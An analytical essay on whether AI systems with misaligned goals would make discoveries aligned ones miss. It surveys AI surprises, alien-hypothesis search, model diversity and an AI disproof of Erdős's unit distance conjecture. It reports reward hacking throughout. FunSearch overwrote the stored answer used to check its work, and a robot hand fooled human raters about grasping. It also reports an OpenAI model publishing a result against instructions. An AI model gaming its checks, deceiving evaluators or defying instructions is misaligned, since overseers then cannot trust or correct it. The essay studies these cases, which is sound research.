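The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon modelled scientific communities in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Each point on their landscape is a way of studying a topic, and its height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Some of the simulated scientists are "followers", who use approaches that others have already tried, while "mavericks" prefer untried ones. Mavericks did much better than followers, and adding some mavericks to a community of followers improved its results. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) that seeking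 new approaches need not be the best strategy. They also said that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions about dividing up the work resulted from errors in their analysis.

The scientists in that debate still agree about which findings are significant. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* drops this assumption and models scientists who judge results by different standards. Under certain conditions, such a community can reach more satisfying results than one whose members share the same standards. This model is much closer to the case of an AI with a different objective. But scientists who disagree about standards usually want to understand the same subject, whereas a misaligned AI might not care whether its research serves anyone else.

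### Discoveries in games and physics

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them. Sixteen are new accounts from the researchers involved, and the others come from interviews and publications. It follows *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which gathered similar stories about evolutionary algorithms and concluded that surprises were common in that field. Both collections consist of memorable cases, and neither includes a count of the runs in which nothing surprising happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often search leads to a discovery.

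The most famous case is from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. According to David Silver, who worked on the program, players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

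Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with sequences of its own, which top players now study and use.

AlphaGo had the same objective as its human opponents, which was to win, and its developers wanted it to win too. Human players also relied partly on rules of thumb about which moves look sensible. These rules were proxies for winning, and in this case they led players to overlook a good move. AlphaGo found the move because it scored moves by their chance of winning rather than by convention.

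A slightly different objective did matter in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war in Europe. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk to each other. People usually play Germany with armies, but Diplodocus concentrated on building a navy and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely effective, because most French players saw no threat from a naval Germany and didn't attack. He believes experienced players could improve their average results by copying the opening, but he avoids playing it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus maximised its average result, whereas Zijlstra also cares about avoiding disasters. This small difference led the program to a strategy that people learn to avoid as they gain experience.

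### The experiment that seemed impossible

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. If two photons are always both red or both green, their entanglement has two dimensions, and adding a third matching colour makes it three-dimensional. The program arranged virtual lasers, crystals and other laboratory parts at random, then calculated what each arrangement would produce. It saved arrangements that produced useful entanglement as new parts, so later designs could build on them.

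Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. He assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later it had found a design with ten. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair. In the program's design, the photons were in a quantum superposition of all coming from the first crystal and all coming from the second, so their source became an extra property that could be entangled.

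After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. The technique was therefore not new, but according to Krenn, nobody had connected it with the more complex entanglement he was studying, and his team generalised it to many other cases by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine photon sources grew as 1, 1, 6, 6240, which matched a known sequence in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. This link let physicists translate questions about quantum experiments into questions about graphs and led to further discoveries, some of which other groups have since observed in the laboratory.

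The story also shows why surprise is a poor measure of novelty. Krenn was surprised partly because he didn't know about Mandel's work. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), which recommends using algorithms to provoke surprising ideas, quotes Alan Turing's admission that machines often surprised him largely because he had not calculated carefully what to expect. The time people would have needed to make the discovery themselves remains a better measure. For example, a learning program known as M-FOS independently found a way to extort an opponent in a repeated game that human theorists had identified less than fifteen years earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that if researchers had run the program a little sooner, they could have recorded its strategy as a machine's discovery.

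### Meeting only the letter of the task

The same collection includes many cases of reward hacking. Researchers trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points, which they assumed would reflect progress in the race. Players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the AI scored about 20% more than human players on average.

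A better search algorithm can find exploits that weaker ones miss. In NetHack, a dungeon game, researchers wanted an AI to make the difficult journey down to a character called the Oracle, and they used a language model's judgments of progress in the game to guide its training. The AI was scored as reaching the Oracle in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but it was actually staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. While it hallucinated, every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to it would look like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had never found the trick, perhaps because they hadn't explored the game well enough.

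Rewarding novelty doesn't prevent this. The programmer Peter Whidden trained an AI to explore the game Pokémon Red by rewarding it whenever the screen looked new. It left the first room quickly but stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different pictures. As in the maze without outer walls, the AI could collect endless novelty without learning anything useful. When Whidden required a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, the AI went on to explore the rest of the map.

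### Does one process produce both?

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. A search algorithm keeps whatever raises its score, so it can't separate a brilliant idea from a loophole unless the score reflects the difference. Krenn's program and the boat-racing AI each got past a limit that people had taken for granted, by a route nobody had foreseen.

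The clearest evidence for the claim comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that produced both kinds of result. FunSearch uses a language model to write short programs, runs them, and builds on the ones that score best. Its developers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. When they read the programs, they noticed that some treated certain points as interchangeable. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry and found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years on a lower bound in the problem. But at other times, FunSearch found the stored correct answer used to check its work and replaced it with one that was easier to match.

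The claim is a convincing account of where the results come from, but it doesn't imply that misalignment helps discovery. The scores for winning at Go, producing a particular kind of entanglement and finding a larger cap set all came very close to measuring what the researchers wanted. The searches produced discoveries where raising the score also served the researchers' purpose, and exploits where it didn't. If FunSearch had only ever altered the stored answer, it would have found no new cap sets.

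Exploits can also prevent discoveries by ending the search too soon. OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play Minecraft by rewarding it for obtaining items it would need to make better ones. It found a glitch that made a crafting table appear in its inventory without being crafted. The reward program counted the table, but the AI couldn't use it to make a wooden pickaxe, which it needed for everything that came later. A research system that found an easy way to fake an early result might get stuck in the same way.

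Dharna and colleagues suggest, however, that strict adherence to any predefined objective may prevent the open-ended exploration that leads to unexpected results, and the maze experiment gives this some support. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to let a search explore freely while keeping a reliable test of success. Lehman and Stanley did this by rewarding novelty and separately checking whether each robot had reached the goal.

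### What an exploit teaches

An exploit always reveals something, but usually only about the test. The boat-racing AI found that the targets in one lagoon reappeared so quickly that hitting them repeatedly scored more than finishing the race. The researchers hadn't known this and could use it to fix their experiment, but it doesn't apply to real boats.

Simulations produce many facts of this kind. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The AI found ways to move that stopped monsters from firing, and ways to make a fireball disappear as it formed. None of this worked in the real game, so the AI had discovered errors in the imitation. Krenn's program also worked entirely in simulation. The important difference is that his simulator calculated the physics correctly, so the program's results could hold outside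 the simulation.

When a search takes place in the real world, an exploit can reveal a physical fact. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical wave. They left out capacitors, the components that normally set the timing, to force it to find an unusual solution. One circuit scored almost perfectly by using the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, instead of generating its own wave. The signals stayed stable for the two thousandths of a second that the test lasted. The algorithm had found that parts nobody intended as a radio could work as one, but it found no new law of nature, because physicists already knew that a strip of metal can receive radio waves.

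A case from fusion research came closer to novel knowledge. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that uses them to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. The AI kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which some of the physicists had not thought possible. It did so partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the AI had found a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, in case it broke the tokamak. The researchers removed those coils from the AI's control and retrained it, and it succeeded without them.

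The physicists learned something true about their machine because the AI's objective did not include keeping it safe. An engineer who knew about the strain would never have tried the strategy. Cases like this are the strongest evidence that a wrong objective can lead an AI to discover things people would not look for. The discovery had limited value because people could not safely use the strategy, and the retrained AI soon provided one that they could. A more fragile machine might have been destroyed before anyone had learned from the experiment.

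A system can learn about the people who supervise it by finding ways to exploit their judgment. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The AI learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. It had found a real weakness in how people judge depth from a single viewpoint, and the researchers responded by adding visual cues. Such knowledge can be correct, and perhaps new, and still make the system harder to supervise.

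### Reversing one part of an objective

The cases so far involve different systems and tasks, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the objective. Urbina and colleagues came closer in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their program designed possible medicines, rewarding molecules for their predicted effect on a disease and penalising them for predicted toxicity. To study how someone might misuse it, they turned the toxicity penalty into a reward. The program then proposed many candidates that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some absent from its training data.

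The researchers did not make the substances, so the candidates are predictions rather than confirmed discoveries. The program did what its users asked, so it wasn't misaligned, but a system that had come to value the wrong outcome could run the same search without being asked. The program needed no additional ability to switch from looking for medicines to looking for poisons, because the knowledge of toxicity meant to help it avoid harmful molecules also helped it find them once the objective changed.

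## Whether unusual goals are needed to find what people overlook

Urbina and colleagues steered their program from medicines to poisons by changing its reward. A search can also change direction without a change of goal if the searcher knows different things or looks in a different place. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, give the example of the information scientist Don Swanson. One body of research linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, to thick blood, and another reported that fish oil thins blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients, and experiments later supported him. Specialists were unlikely to make the connection because nobody worked in both fields.

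Swanson had the same goal as other medical researchers. If most overlooked discoveries are like his, an aligned AI system could make them, and misalignment would add little. Misalignment would matter more if many discoveries were like the tokamak strategy, which the AI found because its objective did not account for damage to the machine.

### Why whole fields overlook the same things

Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that researchers can't evaluate one another's results without agreeing on which problems matter, which methods to use and what counts as evidence. But this agreement leads them to neglect the same questions. A field's favourite method also becomes less productive over time, because researchers first apply it to the cases it suits best.

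In early artificial intelligence, programs that followed explicit rules had quick successes in chess and theorem proving, which drew interest and money away from neural networks for decades. In the life sciences, when a leading researcher dies early, close collaborators contribute less to the field and outsiders contribute more. The outsiders tend to use different approaches, and their work attracts an unusually large share of citations. Citations measure attention rather than truth, but the pattern suggests that a field can change direction when different people work on it, even if they have the same goals as earlier researchers.

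An alien hypothesis is a plausible hypothesis that researchers are unlikely to propose, given their training, fields and contacts. The idea that fish oil could help treat Raynaud's disorder was one, although any doctor could understand it. "Alien science" sometimes refers instead to results that work but that people struggle to understand, as in King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026).

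### Predicting what scientists will think of

Sourati and Evans designed a system that learns which hypotheses scientists are likely to think of, so that it can propose those hypotheses first or avoid them. They define a discovery as the first report that a known material has a known property. The material can be a drug and the property its effect on a disease, as when someone first reports that the antibiotic vancomycin may treat pneumonia.

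The system represents the scientific literature as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items. Each paper is a link that joins its authors and the materials and properties named in its title or abstract.

Random walks through this network imitate the ways an idea might reach a scientist. A walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse), and moves to a random paper that mentions it. It then moves to one of that paper's authors or materials at random, then to another paper involving that author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. A step from one author to another represents a conversation between colleagues, and a step from an author to a material represents that person's experience with it. If two fields share no scientists, a walk rarely crosses from one to the other.

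Sourati and Evans ran 250,000 walks for each property, using papers from the five years before the date of the prediction. They removed the authors' names from the walks and then gave the walks, as if they were sentences, to an algorithm that normally learns the meanings of words from which words occur near each other. The system's predictions were the 50 materials that ended up closest to the property.

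For three energy-related properties, the researchers used about 1.5 million papers and 100,000 candidate compounds. For medicine, they used MEDLINE, about 4,000 approved drugs and 100 diseases. In most tests, the system had only literature from before 2001, and the researchers compared its predictions with what scientists reported over roughly the next 18 years. The share of predictions that came true for the energy properties was about twice as high as for an earlier program that learned only from the text of abstracts. For the diseases, it was 43% higher than for models that used research content alone.

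The difference was largest for COVID-19. Between 36% and 38% of the treatments the system predicted from earlier literature entered clinical trials during 2020, compared with 10% for the text-only program. One of the system's predictions was the hormone progesterone, which few papers had directly connected with coronaviruses. The walks often reached it through research on immunity, the female reproductive system and sex differences in disease. Scientists soon began two trials of progesterone for similar reasons, since fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19 and the hormone can reduce inflammation.

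A drug's entry into a trial shows that scientists thought it was worth testing, not that it worked. The results are therefore better evidence about what scientists pay attention to than about which drugs work, but the rival explanation is about attention. The system could also predict who would make a discovery. Of the 50 authors it ranked as most likely to discover new thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, an average of 40% did so within a year.

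### Turning away from the crowd

To generate alien hypotheses, Sourati and Evans replaced the random walks with a simpler measure, the smallest number of steps in the network between a property and a material. A long path means few scientists are in a position to connect the two. Selecting for distance alone would favour absurd pairs, so the system also scores plausibility by how closely the text of published papers associates the material with the property.

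A parameter called β, which ranges from −1 to 1, sets the balance between the two scores. At −1, the system proposes the pairs most familiar to scientists, and at 1 it proposes the most remote, ignoring plausibility in both cases. At 0, it considers only plausibility. Small positive values favour plausible pairs that few people are likely to connect.

The researchers generated 50 hypotheses at each setting, this time for 400 diseases as well as the energy properties. The further they turned the dial towards remote pairs, the fewer of the hypotheses scientists went on to publish. The published ones also generally took longer to appear, for the energy properties and for about 70% of the diseases. For COVID-19, scientists published none of the hypotheses generated above 0.4 during the study period. Turning the dial towards remote pairs can therefore produce hypotheses that are further from human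 work as measured by time, although the waiting times cover only hypotheses that someone eventually published.

Most of the remote hypotheses had not been tested, so Sourati and Evans estimated their promise with theoretical models, which they had for 178 of the 404 properties. For thermoelectric materials, they used physics calculations of the power factor, a measure of how much electricity a material can generate from heat. For diseases, they measured how close a drug was to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. Average promise did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, whereas the chance that scientists would find the hypothesis fell at much lower values. The best range for β was usually 0.2 to 0.3. In the cases they examined, hypotheses at some settings of β scored higher on average than discoveries scientists had published.

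Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, summarise this difference as an "expectation gap", the average dial setting among promising hypotheses minus the average among those that scientists went on to publish. The gap was positive for the vast majority of the properties they scored, so the system could suggest hypotheses further from scientists' attention without an equal loss of promise. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) had already reported strong power factors among alien thermoelectric hypotheses, except at very high dial settings.

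These scores come from human theories, so they could undervalue a hypothesis that contradicts those theories. They also don't replace laboratory tests. Some of the hypotheses may only look overlooked, because journals seldom publish failures. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that several research groups may try a family of materials and drop it without reporting the failure. A map based on publications would show that family as unexplored.

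### Alien proposals in AI research

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, apply a similar approach to research proposals. They collected 16,068 papers on language models and used a language model to summarise each paper's methods and divide them into short statements. One statement, for example, is that a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. They then grouped similar statements into 273 reusable building blocks, which they call "idea atoms". An average paper contains 3.38 of them.

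One model learned coherence by predicting which atom would come next, given the others in a paper. For a combination S of n atoms, a₁ to aₙ, its score is

C(S) = (1/n) · Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each atom, given the earlier ones. A combination scores highly if its atoms could plausibly belong in the same paper.

A separate model estimated availability, or how likely researchers are to think of a combination. Artiles and colleagues split each author's known atoms into two groups and trained the model to recognise which groups belonged to the same person. It could then compare a new combination with the past work of 39,791 authors. The availability score is the median similarity among the closest few authors. They chose the median so that one person who publishes on everything could not make an idea seem available to a whole community.

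The final score combines coherence with unavailability, the negative of the availability score:

F(S) = (1 − β) · z_C(S) + β · z_U(S)

The z terms express coherence and unavailability in standard deviations above or below average. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7. A combination two standard deviations above average in coherence but only average in unavailability would score 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. One 0.5 above average in coherence and 1.5 above in unavailability would rank higher, scoring 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.2. The researchers scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms and kept the 300 with the highest scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then turned each combination into a short proposal.

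To test whether the scores predicted real research, the team rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025. It ranked 1,143,135 groups of three atoms, and the team compared the top 10,000 with the 2,424 groups that appeared in papers from 2025. Of these, 1,411 were strictly new, meaning no earlier paper in the collection had contained all three atoms.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | Groups found in 2025 papers | Strictly new groups among them |
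|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 21.2 | 12.3 |

A moderate weight on unavailability therefore helped the system find new combinations. But at a weight of 0.6, its 16 strictly new groups were only slightly more than chance would produce, and the team generated its proposals at 0.7. This test can't show whether those proposals are good, because alien ideas should rarely appear in papers within a year. A low score could mean that the ideas are poor or that people have not thought of them yet.

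The team also had people and AI systems judge the proposals. Ten people with postgraduate degrees reviewed ten ideas from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. The alien proposals tied with Claude's own at an average of 4.03, while random combinations scored 3.75 and proposals from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.68. Since random combinations did slightly better than Gemini's deliberate choices, there were probably too few reviews to measure modest differences in quality reliably.

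In a larger comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged proposals in pairs. The alien proposals won 55.6% of their comparisons, Gemini's 54.4%, Claude's 48.9% and the random ones 41.1%. The researchers also gave the 40 ideas that people had reviewed to an automated system, which ran limited experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 ranked the alien reports highest on average. Its judgments of reports matched an individual specialist's 68% of the time, while two specialists agreed with each other 58% of the time. Two of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, so independent tests would be especially useful.

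### Can an aligned system look where people don't?

Both systems serve human aims. Sourati and Evans wanted better energy materials and treatments, and Artiles and colleagues wanted promising research on language models. Telling a system to avoid familiar ideas changes its objective, much as novelty search does, but its users choose that objective because they expect it to help them. A system can therefore find at least some of the plausible hypotheses that people overlook without having unusual goals.

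A misaligned system wouldn't necessarily find these hypotheses either. If it learned from the same papers as people, it would inherit many of their concepts and habits of attention. Bostrom's sand-counting AI might investigate unusual questions about particles, but when it needed a faster algorithm, it could start with the same methods as everyone else. Its unusual goal would help mainly with questions that researchers had neglected because the answers didn't interest them.

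Even then, people could ask an aligned system what a sand counter would study and fund whichever suggestions seemed useful. They might still dismiss the best ones, as the medical system dismissed the research on underwater particles. An aligned system could reduce this risk by spending part of its budget on research it rates poorly.

An aligned system would refuse some research that people have deliberately ruled out. Artiles and colleagues warn that their availability score can't distinguish ideas nobody has thought of from ideas that researchers avoid for ethical or safety reasons, and they recommend screening proposals before release. A misaligned system might keep the proposals that such screening rejects. Its discoveries would be most likely to differ from an aligned system's in these areas, where they could also do the most harm.

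### Does alignment training narrow the search?

Even if aligned systems could in principle find the same things, the training that makes them helpful and obedient might make their ideas more conventional. Developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer, and people may prefer familiar ones.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four versions given different kinds of alignment training. It tested models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models came much closer to choosing every number equally often. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned version chose it most of the time.

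Predictable choices are also a disadvantage in competitive games. In rock paper scissors, the models played against a program that was given the probability of each move they could make. The larger base model won 34.4% of rounds and lost 49.4%, while Meta's aligned version of it won 17.0% and lost 67.1%. In a game of hide and seek, the base model escaped 75.5% of the time and the aligned version 31.0%.

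West and Potts had people compare short poems from the larger base model and two aligned versions of it. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and people liked its poem best on only one. Their preferences were almost unrelated to originality. This suggests that rewarding the answers people prefer could discourage originality, although four topics are too few to establish it.

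*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar difference for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model. The base and aligned versions each gave ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the aligned one. But the method grouped answers by shared pairs of words, so it could count two wordings of the same claim as different answers. Variety is also not clearly desirable in a factual test, because a model that consistently gives the right answer will show little of it.

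### Evidence from open-ended questions and research ideas

A separate worry is that different companies' models give the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 being practically identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

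Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will look similar even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas for the same request still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have given more varied ones. Schaeffer and colleagues confirm the preference for rivers, which appeared in 80.5% of answers from newer models, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

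Bisht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on research ideas. They gave 12 recent models the full text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each, instead of one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 on the materials papers and from 2.6 to 3.1 on the biology papers.

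A laboratory that consults several companies' models may therefore get less variety than it expects. The experiment doesn't show that alignment training is responsible, because it compared the companies' models with one another, not with their base versions, and all the models had just read the same paper. Bisht and colleagues describe their results only as consistent with the idea that alignment training reduces diversity.

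### Recovering variety without changing the goal

Much of the narrowness seems to depend on how people use the models. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude for 300 research ideas in separate conversations, they got the equivalent of 56.5 distinct ideas. When Claude produced all 300 in one conversation, where it could see its earlier suggestions, the figure rose to 197.9. Alignment training therefore had not removed Claude's ability to propose varied ideas, at least when it could choose from a ready-made list of atoms. Even then, 81.7% of the ideas shared at least two of their three atoms with another idea, compared with 51.3% for the alien method. The team did not rate the quality of these particular ideas.

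West and Potts saw something similar with numbers. When the larger models produced ten numbers at a time, three of the four aligned versions spread their choices more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats, which makes a sequence less random, but a research team would usually want a system that avoids repeating itself.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report that prompting alone reliably increases the measured diversity of models' answers. Jiang and colleagues agree that such methods can help, but they also favour changes to training so that users don't all have to choose the right settings. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train for both quality and diversity, and applies the method to scientific ideas.

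A model's training examples also affect how novel its ideas are. In *Structure Liberates* (2026), models trained to reconstruct how real papers developed from earlier research produced more diverse and novel ideas than models trained for open-ended exploration. The paper attributes this to the variety of the examples. Each real paper made its own distinct contribution, while the exploratory examples all came from a single AI model and shared its habits.

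An objective that people chose can also narrow a search. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a model rewarded for ideas with high predicted impact, which encouraged ideas resembling research directions that had already been influential. This may be a sensible way to find good projects, but it could steer the model away from subjects whose importance nobody has yet recognised.

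### AI use and the range of scientific topics

AI use may also narrow science as a whole. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study in which Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and 22% less engagement between scientists.

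Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the choice of problems. AI tools work best with plenty of data and a measurable target, so scientists who use them tend to choose established subjects that offer both. This could happen even if the tools had received no alignment training. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from those who do not, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing AI caused.

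### What a direct test would need

Comparing base and aligned models reveals little about misaligned goals, since lacking alignment training doesn't by itself make a base model misaligned. A misaligned system may be very repetitive if repetition earns a high score. Varied ideas also aren't necessarily correct. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, random combinations were the most diverse, with 250.4 effectively distinct ideas out of 300, but their proposals won the fewest matches and their research reports ranked last.

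None of these experiments gives otherwise identical models different final goals and then compares their open-ended research. Urbina and colleagues came close by reversing one reward, but their program only designed molecules and could not choose what to study. The claim that misalignment leads to discoveries an aligned system would miss therefore depends on theory and isolated cases.

To test whether unusual goals are needed, researchers could train several copies of one base model in the same scientific skills. They would then train some copies to care about preventing disease and others to care about something of no use to people, such as counting sand. A third group would have the medical goal and instructions to avoid familiar ideas. All the copies would have the same papers, equipment and computing power, and would choose their own projects.

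Specialists would check the findings without knowing which copies produced them. The researchers could estimate how far ahead of human work a finding was by training the models only on older papers and seeing when people later published the same result, as Sourati and Evans did. If unusual goals matter in themselves, the sand counters should make correct and useful discoveries that both medical groups miss. If attention is the better explanation, the medical copies that avoid familiar ideas should do at least as well as the sand counters.

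The experiment would be difficult to run. A model might only act as though it cared about sand, so the researchers would have to test each copy's behaviour in new situations. Training a model to care about sand might also damage its scientific skills, so they would have to compare the copies' abilities on the same problems. They would also need many copies with each goal, because two copies with the same goal would probably make some different discoveries by chance.

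## Models that made discoveries while breaking instructions

The closest real case to a misaligned researcher is the long-running OpenAI model that invented PowerCool and published it against instructions. OpenAI reports that the same model also disproved a conjecture that most experts had believed for almost 80 years. People chose both problems, so the case provides little evidence about what a system with lasting goals of its own would study. But it does let us separate the contribution of the model's ability from that of its disobedience.

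### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can have at most seven such pairs, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Mathematicians can't find exact answers for large n, so they study how fast the maximum number of pairs grows as n increases.

A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n pairs, because each point inside it has four nearest neighbours and every pair involves two points. Erdős got more by shrinking the grid so that some of the diagonal steps had length 1. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √65, it has about 8n unit distances. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and the best choices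 give a growth rate of

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n increases without limit, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that for any fixed ε above zero the number of pairs would eventually stay below n^(1+ε).

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction arranges n points so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon supplied one in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives Sawin's exponent as 1.014114. At that rate, doubling the number of points multiplies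 the number of pairs by about 2.02. The best upper limit, proved in 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), so the true maximum remains unknown.

The construction generalises the grid. Grid points correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from a sequence of richer systems called number fields. Each field gives a lattice, or regular grid, in which every point has f coordinates, each a position on a plane. Many steps between lattice points have length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each point produces a set of points on a plane, where those steps still have length 1.

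The number of coordinates f grows along the sequence. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, show that the set has at most Aᶠ points, while twice its number of unit pairs is at least Bᶠ, with A and B staying the same as f grows. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to the power

log B / log A

which is greater than 1. With A = 100 and B = 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02. The difficulty is to find an endless sequence of fields that keeps B above A. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build suitable sequences, called infinite class field towers, but the link with a question about points on a plane took them by surprise.

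### How mathematicians checked the proof

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician familiar with these towers, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced it was correct. Litt, Sawin and seven others then wrote a simplified proof a few pages long. Its exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is enough to refute the conjecture. In Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, describes the model's original proof as completely valid, though people significantly improved it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks a longer argument would have been harder to verify because fewer people would have taken the time to check the details.

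This is very strong evidence that the result is true, but much weaker evidence about how reliable the model is. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the same paper that one success doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### How far ahead of people the model was

The conjecture stood for decades before the model disproved it. Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one a month earlier. But before the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to bring those experts together.

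Most people who worked on the problem probably tried to prove Erdős right. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample, using number fields of limited complexity, but made no progress. He thought of letting the complexity increase, as the model did, but found it a daunting approach that often fails. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number field and take more and more points from it. This gives the same growth rate as the original grid whichever field one picks, so someone doing the calculation would see no hint that moving through a sequence of fields would help.

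Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. In a rough version, the difficulty is 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then takes. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could search through all 2ᵏ sequences of k bits. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, and the next would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin proposed a further hint about using fields of increasing complexity, though he doubted that it would make the rest routine. Gowers suspects that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for some celebrated proofs by people.

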